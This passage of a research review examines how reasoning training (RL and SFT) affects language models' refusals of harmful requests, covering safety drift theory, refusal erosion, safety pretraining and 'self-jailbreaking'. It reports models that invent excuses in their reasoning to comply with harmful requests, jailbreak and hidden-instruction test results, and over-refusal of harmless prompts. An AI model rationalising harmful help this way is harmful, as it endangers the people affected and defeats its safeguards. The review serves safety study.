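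The drops in the mathematics model's harmfulness scores may also have little to do with learning to refuse. On I-BeaverTails, REINFORCE++ cut the model's HarmBench rate from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the DeBERTa score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. If the model had begun to refuse these requests, the DeBERTa score should have fallen much further. Its responses may instead have still been objectionable but too vague or incomplete to count as harmful on HarmBench. A model specialised in mathematics might, for instance, treat a harmful request as a problem to solve and give an incoherent answer. This is a guess, because Cho and colleagues don't report refusal rates or counts of incoherent answers.

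The paper is also inconsistent about which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. Its list of models and its discussion of algorithms both give the mathematics base model, but its table of reasoning scores places the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mathematics base model is much more likely, because the trained model scored 66.2% on GSM8K, close to the base model's 65.6% and far below the instruct model's 91.4%. If the table were right, RL would have raised the instruct model's harmful-compliance rate from 14.5% to 39.4%, and the paper's main conclusion would not hold.

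The instruct models' small drift in safety came with little improvement in reasoning. The 7B instruct model went from 77.2% to 76.2% on MATH-500 and solved two more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The 32B model gained 0.6 points on MATH-500 and solved one more AIME problem. The 7B base model improved much more, from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH-500, with about the same rise in harmful compliance. A longer run that taught the instruct models as much might have weakened their safety more.

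### Why rewarding correct answers might leave safety alone

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting little drift. For a single prompt, they sort the possible answers into a finite number of "token paths", which are roughly different ways of responding. The reference model takes path r with probability p(r), and answers on that path are correct with probability g(r) and safe with probability s(r).

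The argument assumes that RL changes only how often the model takes each path, leaving g(r) and s(r) fixed. This is a strong simplification, since RL presumably also makes a model better at carrying out a given method. Under it, training chooses new path probabilities q(r) to maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ q(r) g(r) − β Σ q(r) log[q(r) ÷ p(r)]

To find the best q, define a candidate:

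q*(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of p(r) × exp(g(r) ÷ β) over all paths, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

g(r) = β log[q*(r) ÷ p(r)] + β log Z

Substituting this expression for g(r) into the objective reduces it to

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = q*. Ideal training therefore keeps the reference model's paths but multiplies the probability of each by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same result for whole responses.

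The effect on safety follows in two steps. Write w(r) for the weight exp(g(r) ÷ β), and let E stand for an average under the reference model. The safety rate after ideal training is E[s × w] ÷ E[w]. Subtracting the original rate, E[s], leaves

change in safety rate = Cov(s, w) ÷ E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), is positive when safer paths tend to earn more reward and negative when they tend to earn less. Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but their proof establishes an equality, so the formula also gives the direction of the drift. When safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and ideal training leaves the safety rate unchanged.

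### A worked example with two reference models

The starting checkpoint determines the reference probabilities in this formula. Suppose a chemistry question has a known answer, and some correct solutions include dangerous detail. The following invented proportions describe how a base model and an instruct model respond to the question.

| Type of answer | Reward | Base reference | Instruct reference |
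|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong but harmless | 0 | 50% | 15% |
| Correct, without dangerous detail | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Correct, with dangerous detail | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| **Harmful share after ideal RL, β = 0.5** | | 42% | 14% |
| **Harmful share after ideal RL, β = 0.0001** | | 50% | 20% |

With β at 0.5, a correct answer has a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39, and any other answer has a weight of 1. For the base model, the average weight is 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6, or 3.56, and the harmful share rises from 20% to about 42% (0.2 × 7.39 ÷ 3.56). For the instruct model, the average weight is 2.60, and the harmful share rises from 5% to about 14%.

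At the much smaller β that Cho and colleagues used for 7B models, ideal training removes every answer that earns no reward, including all of the instruct model's refusals, which had been 60% of its answers. Each model keeps the mixture of correct answers it gave before RL, of which half were dangerous in the base model and one in five in the instruct model.

The instruct model ends up safer here only because instruction tuning also made its correct answers less dangerous. If tuning had made it refuse more often but left half of its correct answers dangerous, half of both models' answers would be dangerous after RL. So even in this idealised setting, a high refusal rate before RL does not guarantee safe answers afterwards on prompts where a dangerous answer can also earn the reward.

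### Where the theorem stops applying

Most harmful requests have no answer that a mathematics checker could mark correct, so every path gets zero reward, all the weights are equal, and the covariance is zero. The theorem therefore predicts no drift on these requests. It also predicts none on an ordinary algebra problem, because every path is safe. Cho and colleagues nevertheless measured changes ranging from −20.4 to +4.0 points, so something outside the theorem must account for much of what they observed.

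The most likely source is parameter sharing. The proof finds the best distribution for each prompt separately, as if the model could adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting any other. A real model uses the same weights to answer algebra problems and bomb-making requests, so an update that improves its algebra can also change its response to a bomb-making request.

The KL penalty offers no direct protection against this, because training computes it only on the training prompts. Two models that give identical answers to every mathematics problem receive the same reward and the same penalty, even if one refuses all harmful requests and the other fulfils them. This is true whichever checkpoint serves as the reference.

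The theorem also describes an optimum that real runs do not reach. With β at 0.0001, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one would be exp(10,000) times those of the reference model. A model at that optimum would almost never fail a problem that the reference could sometimes solve. SimpleRL-Zoo's 7B model missed about 22% of MATH-500. Although those are test problems, an error rate that high suggests that training stopped well before the optimum, and the theorem does not describe how safety changes before that point.

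Cho and colleagues also show that when safety and success are not independent, the drift can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence between the ideal and reference models, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a very small β, this divergence is close to 1/a − 1, where a is the share of the reference model's answers that are correct.

The instruct model in the example answered correctly 25% of the time, so its divergence is 3 and the bound allows a drift of √3, or 173 percentage points. The actual drift was 15 points. A safety rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the bound rules out nothing here. It is uninformative whenever the reference model gets a problem right less than half the time, which is common for the hard problems that RL is meant to teach.

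The theorem doesn't apply to recipes without a KL penalty, such as Magistral's, because exp(reward ÷ β) is undefined when β is zero. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers is equally good, whatever the reference model preferred. If RL without a penalty still causes little drift, there must be another reason.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Two other studies suggest that explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with RL in some runs and SFT in others, and used no KL penalty. When the RL and SFT models did similarly well on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a substantial amount.

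They suggest this happens because RL only reweights answers the model has just written, with no outside text to imitate. RL therefore tends to settle on a solution close to the model's existing behaviour, out of the many possible. Across their language-model runs, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on other tasks fairly well (R² = 0.71). This is useful because it connects the training prompts to behaviour elsewhere, which Cho and colleagues' theorem does not do. However, none of the benchmarks tested whether the models still refused harmful requests.

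Chen and colleagues applied RL to four Llama and Qwen2.5 instruct models, training each on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Their tests for forgetting included safety, measured with WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, two sets of prompts about harmful behaviour. RL again caused no noticeable average drop in performance on the tasks outside training, while SFT caused severe drops.

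They then removed the KL penalty to see whether it was responsible. The results hardly changed for most combinations of model and task, but they did change for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty's coefficient had been 0.05, 500 times the value in Cho and colleagues' 7B runs. If a penalty of that size was mostly unnecessary, the much smaller one probably did little to protect Qwen2.5's safety. However, the published comparison averages the safety tests with the other tasks, so a modest drop in refusals could go unnoticed.

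Both studies started only from instruct models, so they can't show whether a base model would forget less or more, but their explanation implies that drift should depend on how far RL has to move the model. An instruct model that already solves most of its training problems needs to move very little, which fits the small drift in Cho and colleagues' instruct runs. This is also a reason to doubt that drift would stay small in a longer run on harder problems.

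### Two supervised models from the same instruct checkpoint

Cho and colleagues compare the 32B RL model with two models trained by SFT on written-out reasoning, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. All three started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so they began with the same level of harm.

| Model | I-BeaverTails rate | Rate on all requests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (start) | 9.9% | 9.8% | 13.3% |
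| After RL on mathematics | 15.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 27.5% | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 50.3% | 44.1% | 53.3% |

On the full set of requests, s1.1's harmfulness rate rose to 44.1%, about four and a half times that of its starting model. This is well above the 28.6% of the 7B model that Zeng and colleagues trained from a base checkpoint with no safety training. Although the two models differ in size, the comparison shows that starting from an instruct model doesn't guarantee a safer reasoning model, because later training can outweigh the initial advantage.

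OpenThinker remained about as safe as the instruct model on hate speech (5.6% compared with 6.7%) and controversial subjects (5.0% for both), but its rate rose from 16% to 35% on requests involving physical danger and from 10% to 33% on Q-Harm. For s1.1, the rate rose on all five sets.

Cho and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the verifiable reward is what protects safety. The table doesn't support so specific a conclusion, because the three models differ greatly in how much they learned. SFT raised AIME accuracy by 40 points or more, while the RL run raised it by 3.3 points, or a single problem. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of imitation from that of becoming much better at reasoning.

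A fairer test would use an RL model that had also improved a great deal. Zeng and colleagues trained one from the 32B base model, raising its average AIME accuracy from 4.5% to 27.2%, but Cho and colleagues did not test it for harm. Including it would have narrowed the gap in reasoning ability between the models being compared. It would also have allowed a comparison between RL from base and instruct models at 32B.

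Shenfeld and colleagues give a further reason not to blame SFT itself. In a small image-classification experiment, they ran SFT on the correct labels that would keep the model closest to its original behaviour. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with RL. If the same holds for refusals, the harm in s1.1 and OpenThinker came from imitating text unlike what the instruct model would have written, and examples closer to its own writing might have avoided much of it.

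### The same training with and without earlier safety training

Cho and colleagues' base and instruct runs differ in problems and prompts as well as in starting point. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, ran a more controlled experiment on Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. They created a safer starting point by training the base model further on documents and reasoning about harmful requests and ordinary tasks, rather than by using an instruct model. The base model wrote this material, and a larger model filtered it. For the 4B model, the extra stage reduced the average attack success rate from 34.1% to 6.6%.

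Both versions of the 4B model then went through GRPO with the same 5,000 prompts. In one condition, half of the prompts concerned safety and carried a safety reward. In the other, all 5,000 were general tasks with no safety reward. Without the safety prompts, the ordinary base model finished 13.2 points less safe than with them, while the model with earlier safety training finished only 1.4 points less safe. These figures compare finished models with each other, so they don't measure drift during training.

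The starting point still affected safety after RL. When RL included safety prompts, the model with earlier training finished 5.9 points safer than the ordinary base model. Without them, it finished about 17.7 points safer. Its lead before RL was 27.5 points, so most of that lead seems to have survived RL without safety prompts.

As in the Qwen2.5 results, a model that was safer before RL was still safer after it. But this result may not predict how an ordinary instruct model would behave, because Zhao and colleagues taught safety through the same kind of reasoning as general tasks, whereas conventional safety training often teaches little more than how to refuse. The attack success rate was 7.5% when they used the reasoning part of their data in the earlier stage, and 22.8% when they used it for ordinary SFT instead. How a model was made safe may therefore matter as much as whether it had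 any safety training before RL.

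## Refusals that come from pretraining

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests during pretraining, before any safety training. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5's general base model fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than its mathematics base model. Pretraining can also affect how much of a model's safety training survives RL, so two instruct models that look equally safe before RL may differ afterward.

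### Base models that refuse

A 2024 test found that base models often refuse harmful requests, contradicting the claim earlier that year in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they do not. Researchers sent 100 requests from the public JailbreakBench collection to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%.

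These rates depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers formatted each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and in that format an older base model, Pythia-12B, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming that it did not understand or could not help. A polite assistant would probably decline to help with a crime, so a refusal is a likely continuation of such a text. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero also described an assistant, so it may have led V3-Base to refuse some requests in the same way.

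Base models also seem able to recognize which requests call for a refusal. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with prompts that contained a few example responses, including one refusal, but not the requests they answered. The models handled ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as they did with the complete examples. The examples showed how to word a refusal but didn't indicate which requests to refuse, so the models must have learned that distinction in pretraining.

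Measurements of models' internal activations support the same conclusion. A chat model's "refusal direction" is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that base models also show the direction strongly on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones, and concludes that safety training repurposes something the model already has. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes later work that steered base models with the refusal directions of their instruct versions. In the three families above, adding the direction raised the base models' refusal rate to over 88%. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but did not work on LLaMA 1.

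### Competing explanations

One possible source is leaked chatbot text. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many web pages have included its answers, including refusals, and DeepSeek found such pages in V3-Base's training data. This can't be the full explanation, because LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt and often said the model didn't know the answer, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Text written by people may be another source, since they wrote phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" online long before chatbots did.

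Developers may also have made these models more likely to refuse before releasing them as "base" models. Alibaba put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into Qwen2's pretraining, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Some readers of the results also suspected undisclosed safety tuning, but there is no direct evidence of it, and it is unlikely to explain refusals by Pythia, whose training data are public.

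Filtering alone may not produce refusals either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in four ways. The version trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four base models. But their test measured how readily the models continued harmful text, and a model could do well on it without refusing.

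The researchers who tested the three families counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of each answer. This method misses unusually worded refusals and counts answers that apologise and then comply. It also counts "I don't know how to do that", which in a base model may be a plain statement of ignorance. Such a refusal might disappear once RL makes the model more capable, so the 48% figure is weak evidence of how many refusals would survive reasoning training.

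### Six models that differ only in their last pretraining data

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether pretraining affects how well refusals last. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each, about 1% of what came before. Each copy, or branch, received a single kind of text:

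- general web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts

All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. Averaged over three test sets, the web-text branch then refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following. Based on these tests, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the safety-text branch.

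Lu and colleagues next trained both branches with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1,000. The reward depended only on the answer, and each branch's SFT checkpoint served as the reference model for a KL penalty. Both branches learned the task about equally well, with accuracy rising from near zero to 59.4% for the web branch and 58.7% for the safety branch. But the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, compared with only 6.1 for the safety branch.

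The result held across three random seeds, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly 8 to 13 points. The experiment shows that RL with a verifiable reward can damage refusals considerably, even with a KL penalty. In Cho and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct drifted by only 2.3 points. That model was larger and the measure was different, but it also had much less to learn, which fits the idea that drift depends on how far RL has to move a model.

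### Refusal erosion

Lu and colleagues call the loss of refusals "refusal erosion":

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the next training stage

This is safety drift measured in refusals, with a positive number meaning that the model refuses less. They compare each branch with the web branch:

protection = erosion of the web branch − erosion of the other branch

Final refusal rates alone can understate the protection. The researchers repeated the experiment on a second model family, using Pythia-1B and DPO, a form of preference training, instead of RL. The web branch's refusal rate fell from 84.3% to 59.0%, an erosion of 25.3 points, and the safety branch's fell from 79.6% to 69.1%, an erosion of 10.5. The safety branch finished only 10.1 points ahead because it had started 4.7 points behind, but its protection, measured as the difference in erosion, was 14.8 points.

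| Model and later training | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| OLMo, GRPO on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| OLMo, DPO on AI preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo, DPO on human preferences | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Pythia, DPO on AI preferences | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

In the number puzzles, the model had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Both branches again learned equally well, reaching about 40% accuracy, but the protection varied more between seeds. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 16 points, so this result supports the first one but isn't conclusive on its own.

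The erosion a study measures depends on how it detects refusals. Lu and colleagues searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten phrases. Because this method carries the risks described above, they rescored the DPO experiment with WildGuard, which classifies responses by their meaning. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of answers. Average protection across five test sets was 8.2 points with WildGuard and 9.3 with the phrase search.

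### Which text protects refusals

Only the web and safety branches went through RL, so the evidence on the other kinds of text comes from DPO. The mathematical text and the differently filtered web text gave no protection. Educational text helped on some test sets, and its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch in overall refusal.

The text about norms had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. The safety branch therefore probably did not benefit just from more training on phrases like "I cannot". Its text described harmful situations and explained what was wrong with unsafe answers. That may make refusals harder to remove, but the experiment did not test this directly.

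The order of the training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. After DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points over the three test sets in the branch trained on the safety text last, and by 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first. The second drop was no smaller than that of a branch trained without safety text, so another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the protection.

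If larger models behave the same way, developers who prepare their base models for reasoning with midtraining like Olmo 3's might lose the protection from any earlier safety text before SFT begins, because that text would not come last in pretraining.

It is unclear why the protection works. During DPO, the weights of both branches moved by almost exactly the same amount, and their internal activations also shifted by similar amounts, so a smaller change to the safety branch does not seem to explain it. The refusal direction did not clearly separate the branches either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance a model moves may help predict how much it forgets, but these branches lost different amounts of refusal after moving almost equally far.

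### The limits of the protection

The effect shrinks as pretraining gets longer. Lu and colleagues trained later checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on the same 500 million tokens and measured the protection after DPO.

| Pretraining before the last window | Size of the window relative to it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

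The 3.0-point effect at the middle checkpoint varied so much between seeds that the true effect could easily be zero. The proportion of safety text seems to matter, because shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also weakened the effect. There, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. The nearly finished model probably also had less refusal to lose, since even its web branch still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57% for the early checkpoint.

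For a current model such as Olmo 3's smaller base model, a 1% window would need about 59 billion tokens of safety text. That is more than half the size of its midtraining stage and about 270 times the 219 million distinct tokens that Lu and colleagues had. Developers could generate more safety text, but nobody has tested whether the protection would reappear at that scale.

OLMo's safety branch also refused too many harmless prompts. After DPO, its refusal rate, as measured with WildGuard, was 9.8 points higher than the other branch's on toxic requests and 12.8 points higher on prompts that only look harmful. The text had made refusals more durable, including mistaken ones. Pythia did not show this problem, since both of its branches refused about 38% of the harmless prompts. OLMo's safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on a set of capability tests.

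The most serious limitation concerning harmlessness is that WildGuard's ratings of how harmful the answers were differed at most weakly between the two OLMo branches. A model with 1 billion parameters may be too weak to give much real help when it stops refusing, so its answers would be vague or useless. A more capable model might give harmful answers instead. For now, the experiment establishes that pretraining can preserve refusals, but not that it makes the resulting model less harmful.

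### What this means for choosing a starting checkpoint

Developers can't predict from a refusal test before RL how much refusal will remain afterwards. The two OLMo branches were about a point apart on refusals before a short period of arithmetic training and roughly nine points apart after it. A developer could learn more by training each candidate briefly on a simple task with a verifiable reward and measuring its refusals before and after. Lu and colleagues needed only 4,000 training problems for each of their tasks. They also recommend that developers report the data used last in pretraining, which few describe in enough detail for outsiders to use.

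This complicates comparisons between instruct models from different companies. If one loses more refusals than another under the same RL, the cause could be its safety tuning, its pretraining or both. The experiment is weaker evidence about starting from a base model, because every branch had been through SFT before RL began. A base model's refusals, which come from pretraining alone, might be more or less durable than refusals taught by SFT.

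### Safety pretraining followed by RL

Some developers and researchers now deliberately include safety material in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) added dialogues in which one speaker declines a harmful request and explains why. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), models with this kind of pretraining keep their safety substantially better under later fine-tuning than models that learned safety only after pretraining. However, most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

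Sam and colleagues introduced safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and later fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the model whose safety material started after 20% stayed safest. In all three schedules the safety material continued to the end of pretraining, so this result is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text must come last.

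In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short moral reflections into the pretraining documents of a model with 3 billion parameters. Adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining protected the model against jailbreaks at least as well as adding them throughout, but they had to be added from the beginning to change how the model resolved moral dilemmas. Late safety text may therefore be enough for refusals but not for broader values. These models went through SFT but not RL. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of training on text about well-behaved AI systems persist through SFT and DPO, but it did not test RL either.

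Tests that include RL give mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) described an experiment with three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One was trained on 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems behaving well, another on as many about them behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. They still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The good and bad documents had mostly similar effects on realistic tests of chat behaviour, such as deception, and tests of the model acting as an agent showed no significant difference.

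The amount of text may be one reason. OpenAI does not say how many tokens the model was pretrained on, but if it was more than 3.4 trillion, the documents made up less than 0.01% of them. Lu and colleagues found almost no protection at that proportion. The type of text could also matter, since the documents were fictional scenarios about AI systems rather than examples of harmful requests with critiques.

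Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that RL can weaken the influence of earlier training documents more than SFT does. They trained models on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of rules even when doing so reduces profit. They then trained the models on decisions where the charter and profit favored the same choice, and tested them on new decisions where the two conflicted. With SFT, the documents increased charter-following by 34% over a control model. With GRPO and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and the model usually chose profit.

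When the model reasoned first, the documents had a moderate effect before RL, and this effect shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model's reasoning often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, before the model made the profitable choice anyway. So a model can recall the documents without acting on them, and asking it about its rules would not reveal the change in its behavior.

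Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about the company's constitution, which states how Claude should behave. These versions behaved better than a baseline, and the advantage lasted through RL. However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, unlike reasoning RL, so it reinforced what the model had learned.

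Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3 experiment is still the best evidence that safety learned in midtraining can persist under a reward that doesn't measure safety. Its midtraining material included worked reasoning about harmful requests. Baines and colleagues found that such demonstrations matter. When they removed examples of two of the charter's rules and kept only descriptions, the documents had less influence on whether the model followed those rules. This may partly explain why OpenAI's fictional scenarios had so little effect.

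Geodesic Research, a British AI safety organisation, argues that the field has not yet seriously tested how far a good starting point can protect a model during RL for capabilities. It has begun to test this on large open models, using long agentic tasks. These runs should be a harder test of a model's earlier training than a few thousand arithmetic problems were.

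## What instruct models lose during reasoning training

In the Qwen2.5 experiments, instruct models kept most of their safety advantage through RL on mathematics. Their refusals can still fail in ways that a single kind of test misses. After reasoning training, some models write that a request is harmful and then give a reason to help anyway. Others still refuse plain requests but write harmful search queries if they start searching before refusing. Much of the evidence comes from models trained by imitation, so only part of it applies to RL.

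### Self-jailbreaking

Users can jailbreak a model by giving an innocent reason for a harmful request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes reasoning models that supply such a reason themselves in the chain of thought. When asked for a way to steal shoppers' card details, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, but that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though the request had not mentioned security work. It then gave a plan. In other cases, the chain of thought treated the request as fiction, imagined a good outcome, or suggested that the act might be legal where the user lived.

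Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without disguising the requests. A judge model scored each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack. The success rate was below 5% for the models before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% afterward. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the successes, so many harmful answers had another cause.

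| Reasoning model | Starting checkpoint, as Yong and Bach list it | Training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Qwen | SFT |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1 | SFT |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4-mini | SFT and RL |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Instruct, through an R1-distilled model | RL |
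| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3 | RL |

The list identifies an instruct checkpoint for only four of the nine models, the three s1.1 models and Nemotron. If any of the other five started from a raw base model, its low "before" rate comes from a different checkpoint than the one that was trained, so the increase does not measure safety drift.

The list also contains little evidence about RL. Five of the models learned to reason by SFT alone. Nemotron's RL began from a model that had already imitated R1, so its increase over Qwen2.5-Instruct includes the effect of that imitation. UniReason, trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems, is the only listed model that used RL without earlier imitation.

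UniReason's high rate is hard to reconcile with Cho and colleagues' results, in which instruct models drifted by at most 4 points. UniReason may have started from a less safe checkpoint or learned more during training. The test was also strict, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail can score a 2, which counts as a success. Yong and Bach also limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens, which may have cut some models off before they reconsidered. The same scoring rule applied to the starting models, so the low threshold can't explain the whole increase.

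### Higher compliance and lower perceived harm

To find out why this happens, Yong and Bach looked inside s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. They used the same idea as the refusal direction. They gave the instruct model system prompts telling it either to help with everything or to decline everything, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. This gave a "compliance" direction. A second set of prompts, telling the model to regard every request as harmful or as harmless, gave a "perceived harmfulness" direction. At each layer of the model, the score is

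score = (activation · direction) ÷ ‖all layers' directions‖

where the dot product measures how strongly the activation points along the direction, and the divisor is the combined length of the direction vectors from every layer.

Before writing any reasoning, s1.1 already scored far higher than the instruct model on compliance with harmful requests. The researchers found no instances in the training data of common phrases such as "hypothetical" or "maybe the user", so s1.1 had not learned its excuses for complying there. But every training example showed a problem followed by an attempt to solve it, which may be enough to teach a general habit of complying.

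The chain of thought then adds to the effect. In 102 cases the researchers labelled by hand, a sentence containing an excuse raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The researchers then regenerated each sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, keeping everything before it the same. The replacement sentences barely changed the scores (−0.2 and +0.1), which is good evidence that the excuses themselves caused the larger changes.

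Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, s1.1 refused more often. When they added s1.1's excuses to the requests, the original instruct model became more likely to comply. The instruct model was therefore already vulnerable to such excuses, and reasoning training produced a model that writes them on its own.

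The trained models can still tell that the requests are harmful. Three of them answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time when asked directly whether each StrongREJECT request was safe. However, every request in that test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Yong and Bach also report that the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. This figure is partly circular, because they defined self-jailbreaking for the judge as making excuses despite understanding the harm.

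It is less clear how harmful the model represents a request to be before it starts reasoning. Both s1.1 and the instruct model appeared to represent the requests as unsafe under one method and safe under the other, depending on whether the researchers computed the direction from activations on the prompt or on the response. Perceived harmfulness fell at the excuses with both methods. Most of this analysis concerns one model trained by SFT, so it doesn't establish that RL has the same effect on a model's activations.

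Adding a little safety reasoning to s1.1-7B's training data cut its attack success rate from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but the model had become less compliant in general and refused anyway. A developer who reads only the final answers would miss these excuses.

### Llama 3.3 70B after imitating R1

DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning, a process called distillation. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares one of these models with Llama 3.3 70B, the safety-trained model it was built from. The table gives the percentage of cases that each model handled safely. For the last two tests, this is 100% minus the published attack success rate.

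| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from AIR-Bench | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in other text | 74.9% | 61.0% |

The distilled model was less safe on five of the six tests, with the largest drop on code interpreter misuse. The jailbreak results are an exception, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all of their tests. They found cases where reasoning models noticed a disguised danger during their chain of thought and then gave a relatively safe answer. The distilled model was also 11 points safer on AIR-Bench's requests for hateful content.

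When both models gave unsafe answers to the same AIR-Bench request, two reward models generally rated the distilled model's answer as more helpful. Its answers tended to be more detailed and better organised. A harmful-compliance rate does not capture this change because it counts vague and detailed harmful answers equally.

This comparison doesn't show the effect of RL, because DeepSeek made the distilled model by using SFT to train Llama to imitate R1. RL would have reinforced Llama's own answers instead. The loss of safety could come from training on another model's text, from R1's own weak safety behavior, or from both. The s1.1 and OpenThinker models, which were also trained by imitation, lost safety too.

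### Training instruct models to search

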